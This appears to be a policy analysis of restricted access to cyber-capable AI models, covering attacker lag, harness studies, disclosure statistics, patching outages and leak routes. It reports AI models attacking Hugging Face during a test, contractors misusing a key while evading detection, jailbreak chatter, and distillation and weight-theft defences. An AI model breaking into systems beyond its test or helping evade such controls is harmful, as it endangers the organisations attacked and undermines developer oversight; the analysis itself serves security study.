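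A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the flaw as secret until attackers have a comparable model. The fix alerts them to it on day 60, and for the next 90 days they may not need a very good model to attack customers who haven't installed it. Faster installation would shorten that period, which no access policy can do, and the third row shows that it would also finish before the 4-month lag ends. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations in December to address vulnerabilities in their internet-connected systems "within hours, not days". Many hospitals and utilities take much longer than that.

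Downloading a model also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint Security said in June that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. But he also thought that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware that researchers had seen in use weren't very good, according to Axios' *China's new open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. His remark predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but it suggests that ordinary criminals may lag by more than 4 to 7 months. A state that builds its own model, or copies one by training on its answers, may lag by less, and outsiders would probably not know.

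### How much the harness adds

The lag estimates compare models, but an attacker uses a whole system, which also includes tools, instructions and some way to check the results. If most of the capability comes from these other parts, restricting access to the model may do little to limit attackers.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested this with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.) They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type, along with harmless code that looked suspicious. Then they built a pipeline to find the flaws. In the first stage, fixed search patterns picked out risky code, and several copies of the model, each with its own role, examined it. In the second stage, the pipeline ran the program on awkward inputs,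 many written by hand, while a standard tool checked for memory errors.

The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the handwritten inputs, the search patterns and a step that tidied up the labels, the model, working largely on its own, could not cause a crash that confirmed any of the nine. It pointed to two of the vulnerable places in the code but correctly named the type of only one. Some of the inputs it proposed still contained placeholder text.

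Handmade search patterns and inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the pipeline had already found the only one that the researchers credited the model with finding. Tests like this can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the researchers' code read the answers from comments in the program and reported a perfect score, though they caught the mistake.

One planted target can show that a score for a whole system is a poor measure of the model inside it, but not that a cheap model with a clever harness will find flaws in Windows. Riegler and his co-authors revised the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so 9 out of 9 was close to guaranteed, and they admit that the result doesn't generalise. They rely instead on the gap between the model's results with and without the harness, since work on the harness couldn't have helped the model without it.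 They didn't try larger models, so it's unclear whether a better model would have needed the handmade parts. A supporter of restriction could also cite the result, since it suggests that someone with a weak model and no expertise can do almost nothing.

Riegler and his co-authors also describe a study of AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. This study is stronger evidence because it involved real software. On one benchmark, success rates with the same model ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, two of them critical, and the vendor confirmed all ten. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which is within reach of a state or a large criminal group but beyond most amateurs.

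In September 2025 Anthropic detected a real campaign of this kind, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and used it against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It cites analysts who say that most of the tools were simple and open source, and that the coordination and volume were new. This partly supports the harness argument, but the group still chose a leading commercial model for its harness, presumably because a weaker one would have done worse.

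Riegler and his co-authors concede that restrictions "do buy time". They think restrictions work against particular attacks on particular products but do much less to stop the general spread of the capability, and they cite AISI's results for GPT-5.5 as support. They also accept that a developer can't know everything its model will do in other people's harnesses, and that this is a good reason to be careful about who gets the model. They call restriction necessary but not sufficient.

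That conclusion seems right, but it supports open access less than the 9 out of 9 might suggest, because defenders can build harnesses too and can put a better model inside. The harness argument matters most for the lag estimates. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly, so a skilled group could be somewhat less than 4 to 7 months behind the leading models.

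### When safeguards stop the defenders

Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best-known case of safeguards hindering a real defender. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to help reconstruct them.

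Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading models through commercial services. This "did not work" because their requests had to include real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. So they ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running it there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a second-hand account, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

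When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the attack during a test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators had to rely on a free Chinese model to investigate an attack by an American company's models. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the choice of model drew more attention than the attack.

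The Hugging Face case is good evidence against crude safeguards but much weaker evidence against restricting the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigators, although by AISI's measure it was several months behind the best closed models. They needed a model that would read the evidence, not a stronger one. Mythos 5 without safeguards would also have worked, but so would an ordinary model with a better filter, or an account the provider had approved in advance, such as Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI introduced in August.

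Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to check it before an incident. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this advice because its business is distributing open models, but the reasoning is sound. The advice is less useful to a small hospital, which probably has neither the hardware nor the staff to run the model. It also depends on developers continuing to release open-weight models, which help attackers too.

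David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models "handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also repeated one developer's uncorroborated claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help.

Sacks has a point, because a refusal protects people only if the person asking can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Blocking Hugging Face's logs protected nobody. But in the joint assessment, Kimi K3 couldn't produce the most serious kind of exploit for any of the 41 flaws, so a closed model that refused to write one in July was still withholding a capability from attackers. Each new open model leaves fewer requests worth refusing, and a safeguard that made sense in April may only hinder honest users by December.

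Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks. According to Riegler and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time. A developer could test its refusals against the same baseline. However, that comparison would leave out the benefit of denying help to criminals who can use a hosted service but lack the skill and equipment to run an open model privately.

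### Whether "too dangerous to release" is marketing

Sceptics also suspect that developers call their models dangerous to help sell them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, so they promote a series of small improvements and make announcements that might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", the old sales tactic of frightening customers. Anthropic did stand to gain, because an invitation to join Glasswing was worth more if only 50 organisations had one.

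Whatever Anthropic's motives were, Mythos Preview was roughly as capable as the company claimed. The best evidence comes from testers who don't sell the models. AISI confirmed in April that Mythos Preview could do what no earlier model had done. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite, which left few tasks hard enough to measure them. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves accept that frontier models are still becoming more capable.

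GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, but OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards while Anthropic kept its model back. The tests therefore don't show that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. Capability alone can't explain the different decisions, which also depended on how good each company thought its safeguards were and how much risk it would accept. The tests also don't show that attackers were waiting for such a model. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet.

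They are equally doubtful about reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face, because that description distracts from OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards and its failure to isolate the test. Limits on who could buy GPT-5.6 Sol would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was running the models itself.

The tests are also not fully independent. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3, but to measure a closed model's full capability, AISI needs a version without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Riegler and his co-authors object that this lets the companies whose claims need checking decide who may check them.

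## Whether early access has made software safer

AISI's tests measured what the models can do, so they can't show whether software became harder to attack after Apple, Microsoft and the other Glasswing members searched it with Mythos Preview. The best attempt so far to find out is a study that Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, published in November 2026. He used public records, which exist for most vulnerabilities and often include who found the flaw, how severe it is, and whether attackers have used it.

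### The firms with access and the firms without

Mosk counted thirteen firms as having access: the twelve launch partners (including Anthropic itself) and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join. Many also make products similar to those of the firms with access, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

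His data cover 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Nearly all come from the CVE List, the international catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities, and 720 appear only in China's national database. He used one catalogue from CISA and another from the security firm VulnCheck to see which vulnerabilities attackers had used.

Disclosures were also rising elsewhere, so a simple before-and-after count would be misleading. Mosk estimated how much faster the members' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did from October 2025 to September 2026. For each firm and month, he took log(1 + N), where N is the number of vulnerabilities published, and adjusted for the firm's usual level and for anything that affected all firms that month. After these adjustments, the estimated effect of access was 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, members disclosed about 120% more than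 they would have if their disclosures had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. For a firm that had averaged 29 disclosures a month, that is about 36 more a month.

The raw rise was larger, from 29 to 116 disclosures per member per month, but about two thirds of the members' disclosures after the June expansion came from Microsoft and Google. Using the logarithm keeps these two companies from dominating the estimate.

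All this assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing, and there are reasons to doubt it. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members, which include some of the world's largest software makers. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese group's vulnerabilities, and a router maker is not a close match for Microsoft. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what anyone can share abroad. Tighter official control after April would have reduced Chinese disclosures for reasons unrelated to AI, but they rose from 157 to 193 a month, and Mosk found no sign of a shift in how they became public.

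He also varied the comparison. The percentages below follow from his coefficients, except the one for the 27 named firms, which he gives himself:

| Version of the comparison | Extra disclosures by members |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 120% |
| Without Google, the most influential member | 100% |
| Members allowed their own upward trend since 2024 | 99% |
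| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | 90% |
| Separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 | 40% |
| Imaginary launch in April 2025 | No effect |

Nine Russian firms added only 10 vulnerabilities, so they hardly matter. The rows for Opus 4.6 and the 26 large firms matter more. Members could use public American models as well as Mythos Preview, while Chinese firms could use none of Anthropic's models. When Mosk accounted separately for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell by almost half. However, this version doesn't cleanly separate the two models' effects, because it attributes March's effect to Opus 4.6 even though members already had Mythos Preview that month.

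The 26 large firms, which include Oracle, Intel and Adobe, are a better test of what a small group gained over its peers, because they could buy the same public tools. The 40% estimate is only borderline significant. Mosk limited it to the first two months because any of the 26 might have joined in June. Oracle's disclosures, for example, rose from 28 per month before the launch to an average of 719 per month from June to September, but Anthropic had not published a full list of new members, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos was the reason. The members' lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than it later became.

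Access to Mythos Preview therefore probably raised disclosures, but the 120% gain is relative to firms with much weaker AI tools. The gain relative to an American competitor with a subscription to the best public model may have been much smaller.

### What the members found

The increase included high-impact vulnerabilities, those that can do more damage than the median flaw, which rose by about 150%, or 23 more per member per month. Flaws that an attacker can exploit across a network without an account roughly doubled, as did complex weaknesses such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm. Models find memory errors most easily, but they evidently found many other kinds of flaws too.

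Mosk checked whether companies had simply published a backlog of old flaws. The check measured the time between the day someone reserved a catalogue number for a flaw and the day the flaw became public. For members, the median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise. The measure is imperfect because a company can reserve a number late, but the figures would have looked very different if companies had released a backlog.

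Members' own security teams found about 4 of the published flaws per firm per month before they had access and 32 afterwards. This eightfold rise is the most direct evidence that access to the model helped. However, outsiders' reports also rose, from 18 to 54 per firm per month. Known outsiders account for more of the raw increase than members' own teams (about 42% against 32%, with the finder unknown for the rest). Some of these outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so much of the increase in flaws found in members' products must have come from people using other tools.

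Epoch AI's separate count of serious flaws also shows the surge. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. The article adds that OpenAI's Daybreak programme probably contributed.

### Where the independent researchers went

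When a company searches its own code with a strong model, people who earn their living from bug bounties have fewer easy flaws left to find. To see how they responded, Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one vulnerability published in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it, after adjusting for their earlier output. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other vendors outside China. Researchers were no more likely to stop publishing altogether.

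This looks like a useful side effect, because it moves skilled people toward software that no Glasswing member was searching, but the numbers per person are tiny. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on members' code, the drop is about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. They had published about one flaw in other vendors' code every four years, so two and a half times that rate is still low. The number of flaws they found in members' code had also begun to fall gradually during 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and Mosk accepts that part of the drop may be a continuation of that decline.

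The 57% is also easy to misread, because outside reports to members tripled overall. Most of the increase came from researchers with no credited finds in 2024. Established specialists moved some of their effort elsewhere, and many new researchers, probably using AI tools of their own, took their place.

### A smaller share exploited, but no fewer attacks

Mosk found no sign that the surge led to more attacks on people who hadn't installed the fixes, which was a risk because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the members' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

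That sounds like a large drop in attacks, but an example with invented numbers shows that it need not be one:

| Illustrative case | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After access, same number exploited | 2,500 | 14 | 0.56% |
| After access, some attacks prevented | 2,500 | 9 | 0.36% |
| After access, more flaws exploited | 2,500 | 20 | 0.8% |

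The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit would fall by 0.84 percentage points, almost exactly the drop Mosk measured, even if they exploited the same 14 flaws as before and no attacks were prevented. It would fall even if they exploited 20. The share is a poor measure of safety when the number of disclosures changes this much.

The number of exploited flaws is a better measure than the share, and it did not change relative to the 26 large firms outside China. Members published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk concludes that the lower share reflects dilution and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The estimates rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

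He had to use the large firms for this count because the Chinese group has too few cases. Attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 of the members' flaws. The first evidence of attacks also appears much later for Chinese products, typically 175 days after publication, while for members' products it usually appears by the day of publication.

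The unchanged count is still mildly good news. A standard scoring system rated the extra vulnerabilities about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Yet attackers don't seem to have used the extra vulnerabilities. This fits Mosk's suggestion that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws that gain them the most. If so, the additional disclosures did little harm in the first months, but attackers' capacity may grow once they have models that write exploits for them.

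To prevent attacks, members must find flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used first. The clearest sign of this would be fewer zero-days (flaws that attackers are already using when they become public) in members' products, but the number of zero-days did not change. The share of flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms elsewhere. However, companies often publish a zero-day because they have detected an attack, whereas a model can find a flaw by reading code before any attack is detected. Adding many flaws found this way lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same.

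That doesn't prove that access prevented nothing. Mosk argues that before the launch, attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit should appear later. His count also includes only flaws published up to May, two months after the launch, and members have only about four zero-days a month. If access had halved that rate, the two-month total would have dropped from about eight to about four. But a count that averages eight is four or lower about one time in ten by chance, so even a large benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

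### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Mosk counts only the flaws that companies disclosed. A company that removes 1,000 flaws may have removed half of those that exist or a hundredth. At Mozilla, a new model found roughly twice as many flaws as the one before, which suggests that many remain even in software that models have already searched.

One researcher found that fixes came no slower among the flaws he could see. Using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' finds to vendors and publishes them once a fix exists, he ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The median fix from Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, still shipped within a day. But before members had early access, they fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and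 disclosed.

That omission could be large. Anthropic said on 2 June that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It did not say how many they had fixed, and it described verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. Most of the 10,000 were still undisclosed in late May, according to Mosk. His main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 include flaws found by about 40 other organisations, disclosures sped up after June, and a company may repair its own online service without publishing the flaw. Even so, members were probably finding flaws much faster than they could repair them.

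OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, warns that vendors' counts of security issues are largely self-reported and not directly comparable. It cites Anthropic's estimate that its tools found 6,202 serious issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects, while IBM credits Mythos Preview with finding 3,900 in open-source software.

Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a public tally from a separate open-source initiative, gives a better idea of repair rates. In late August it listed 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 had a proposed fix waiting for approval. The remaining 1,357 had no fix in progress, though maintainers had examined and closed some of these reports.

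Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are less able than Microsoft to take on extra work. In May Linus Torvalds, Linux's founder, called the private list for reporting its security flaws "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept sending in duplicates. By August the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

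Most of these reports are no longer junk. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January because of the many worthless AI-written reports, but by April a higher share of reports described real flaws than before AI tools became common. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) relates that Stenberg still told readers to expect maintainer overload to get "even worse", because maintainers have to write a fix for a valid report but can dismiss a bad one. The researchers who left members' code may therefore be sending valid reports to projects with too few people to handle them.

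Mosk also can't see whether anyone installed the fixes. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports a survey by the EU agency ENISA in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. The earlier head-start example used an invented figure of 90 days for installation, which would be too short for almost half of these providers. These companies run systems for other organisations, so their delays leave their customers exposed too.

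### The European review

In November 2026, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, published a review of 27 software projects they had searched with several leading models, including OpenAI models available through Daybreak. According to OpenAI, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them.

This is good evidence that the models can produce reports worth a maintainer's time, at least when experts run them. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but maintainers judged the reports, and they have no reason to accept false ones. The percentage doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, and OpenAI's summary omits both the total number of issues the models flagged and the number that maintainers fixed. If the reviewers sent maintainers only the most convincing finds, the confirmation rate for everything the models flagged could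 be much lower.

ENISA's earlier work with an OpenAI model found four vulnerabilities, all now fixed. The worst was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether anyone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could potentially reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

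CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers, and checked each one on real equipment. MikroTik then released fixes, and OpenAI reports that the team confirmed these stopped the attacks it had observed.

Attackers were using similar tools. In the same month, CERT-EU detected a campaign against the European Commission by hackers using ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, according to a weekly digest by ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution.

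### The November outages

A rushed repair can also do damage. On 21 October 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA urged organisations to patch PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, or to take affected systems offline if they couldn't. Researchers had used AI to help find two critical PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

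On 17 November the NSA's internal network for classified information went down, and the agency staggered its employees' arrival times. The NSA called this a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. In a television interview that day, Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching PHP had caused some systems "to not come back up" as expected.

The outage followed several others within days. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States, and Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, both Glasswing members, also had disruptions. Some people suspected a common cause. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relates that two unnamed sources told Nextgov/FCW that most of the outages seemed to result from efforts to patch vulnerabilities quickly with AI. Wall Street executives and the NSA also told members of Congress that rushed fixes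 for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems, according to a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that ASPI summarises.

The organisations themselves gave different explanations, collected in Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). The FAA blamed routers in Texas and Arkansas that had flooded its systems with data. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug in its on-site hardware. Microsoft traced its trouble to a network upgrade and said it was "not related to cyber or AI". Companies have reasons to play down a botched security fix, but officials have at least supported the FAA's account, telling Congress that a contractor had been replacing old copper lines when a router overloaded the network.

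Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the recent outages were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. He also said that the rate of patching was increasing. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, thought the NSA outage looked like a failed patch or update, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

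There is therefore good evidence that hurried patching caused the NSA outage, but this explanation is unproven for the rest. The evidence for a connection to early access is even weaker. The Vanguard USA notes that The Record, a cybersecurity news site, could not establish whether AI or people had found the PHP flaw, and none of these accounts credits a model from Glasswing or Daybreak.

The connection is clearer for Java4Shell, a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely through the programming language Java. According to ASPI, the security company Calif says it found the flaw with GPT-6 Cyber, the model OpenAI reserves for approved Daybreak Red customers. Oracle patched it, and on the day the NSA's network failed, CISA was urging everyone to install a fix for a critical Java flaw immediately. Nobody has tied that flaw to the outages, but organisations that run Java had to choose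 between testing the update first, which gave attackers time to study it, and installing it at once, with the risk that their systems wouldn't restart.

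## How access leaks from one tier to another

A head start lasts only while the restricted capability, and the flaws it has turned up, stay with the people who should have them. Five things can escape:

- use of an account
- the model's answers, which a rival can use to train a copy
- the weights
- the vulnerabilities the model has found
- the actions of an AI agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) when it does things its user had no authority to do

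The number of leaks is a poor measure of the damage, because a developer can close a stolen account minutes after noticing it, but nobody can take back a copied file.

### Accounts in the wrong hands

An outsider can get into an account with a stolen password, with an insider's help, or through a route the developer forgot to close. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and kept using the model. The article appeared two weeks after the announcement and relied on one unnamed person and some documents.

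According to Bloomberg's account, as relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where Anthropic kept the model, using information about the company's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group did not use Mythos Preview for attacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that they stuck to harmless jobs like building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Anthropic said at the time that it had found no breach beyond its vendors' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

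Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes what is probably the same incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to models they weren't authorised to use, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they took no weights or customer data. The Next Web doesn't connect this with Bloomberg's story, but the month, the involvement of contractors and the two weeks of access all match.

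The 90 minutes are less reassuring than they sound, because they are counted from when the tip arrived. The leak came through vendors whose staff help to train the models, not through any of the roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's platforms for this work between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic found only a few people who had misused the key, but it had checked the members of Glasswing far more carefully than the people who could reach the model through the vendors.

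Stricter logins, such as the hardware keys OpenAI requires in Daybreak, make accounts harder to steal. To catch someone who already has a working login, a developer has to monitor what the account does, preferably over weeks, because a hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of that report, says that attackers had used customers' stolen accounts or keys against those customers' own systems. Anthropic caught several of the attackers only by looking across many requests.

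Investigating misuse requires records. Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A bank may reasonably not want a supplier to hold a month of its source code and unfixed flaws, since a thief would want those records too. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced to avoid this problem, which monitors automatically for misuse but keeps no customer data. This removes one target for thieves, though it presumably leaves investigators with less to examine if they learn about misuse later.

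Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic reported finding no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly reassuring, but the contractors had used Mythos Preview for two weeks before anyone told Anthropic, so the company can't be sure of finding every unauthorised user, especially one who behaves like an ordinary customer.

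### Answers that train a copy

A rival can copy a model without access to its weights by training another model on a large number of its answers, a method called distillation. For hacking and programming, the most useful training material is often the text the model writes between steps, because it shows what the model tried, what failed and how it selected the next step.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on its models' answers on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee earlier that month. Both companies compete with the firms they accused, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls, so they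 had reasons to publicise the problem. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so this kind of copying is hard to spot.

These campaigns came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when anyone with a false name and a way to pay could try to open an account for its best released model. Nobody could open 24,000 fake accounts in a group as small as Glasswing. The remaining danger is a dishonest member, or a thief who steals an honest member's saved sessions and trains a model on them.

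Either could hide in normal work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a copying attack as successful only if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and really improves the copy's abilities. An organisation with 25 users, the usual limit in Anthropic's top tier, would produce 10,000 transcripts in 20 working days if each user ran 20 sessions a day. A security team scanning a large product could easily work at that pace.

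Anthropic's main technical defence is to make its models' transcripts less useful for training other models. Its models show a summary of their reasoning in place of the original. For Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and paraphrases most of the text between steps. Anthropic tested these measures by training models on transcripts of real use. The measures clearly reduced how much those models improved at programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them. As of the report, they applied only to Fable 5, so preventing leaks from Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, depended on Anthropic choosing its users well. The paraphrases also give honest users less detail, for example when a researcher wants to know why the model suspects a flaw.

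Ee and Kraprayoon call this kind of copying "profoundly difficult to stop". Anthropic points out that a copy is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and if the copier publishes the copy's weights, everyone gets a model without them. It is much less clear how much copying has helped anyone catch up. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic's accusation, but rivals also improve through their own research, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much, if at all, copying Claude improved Kimi K3.

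### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own machines without an account, train away its refusals, and use it on any target without the developer seeing the requests. An outsider might break into the servers that store the weights, an employee might copy them, or a partner that holds its own copy might lose it.

A model can leak when its developer gives the weights to selected users. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get all the copies removed. A year later, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Both models were far worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid handing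 over weights by running their models themselves or through cloud providers, so a dishonest Glasswing member can misuse Mythos Preview but has no weights to pass on.

That leaves the developer's servers and those of its cloud providers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, a block on unapproved programs, and a cap on how fast data can leave. The cap works because the weight files are big. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy that in under 40 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 62 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

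Anthropic designed these protections against criminal gangs, political hackers and corporate spies. It does not claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider, or a state that attacks with a chain of new zero-days, and it says no leading developer meets that standard. So it doesn't expect to keep out the attackers most likely to want the weights for espionage or war. This gap may grow, because models that find zero-days could put such chains, which used to be a fair sign of a state's resources, within reach of smaller groups. Anthropic adds that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive each time a developer makes accounts harder to abuse or answers harder to copy.

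### Stolen findings

A thief can also steal what a model has found without using the model itself. The best-known example, which did not involve AI, began in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files across a network.

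Microsoft had published a fix on 14 March, a month before the release. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, a new form of ransomware called WannaCry spread around the world, using EternalBlue to pass from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which would mean that a hostile state had hit hospitals with a tool lost by one of the world's most secretive agencies.

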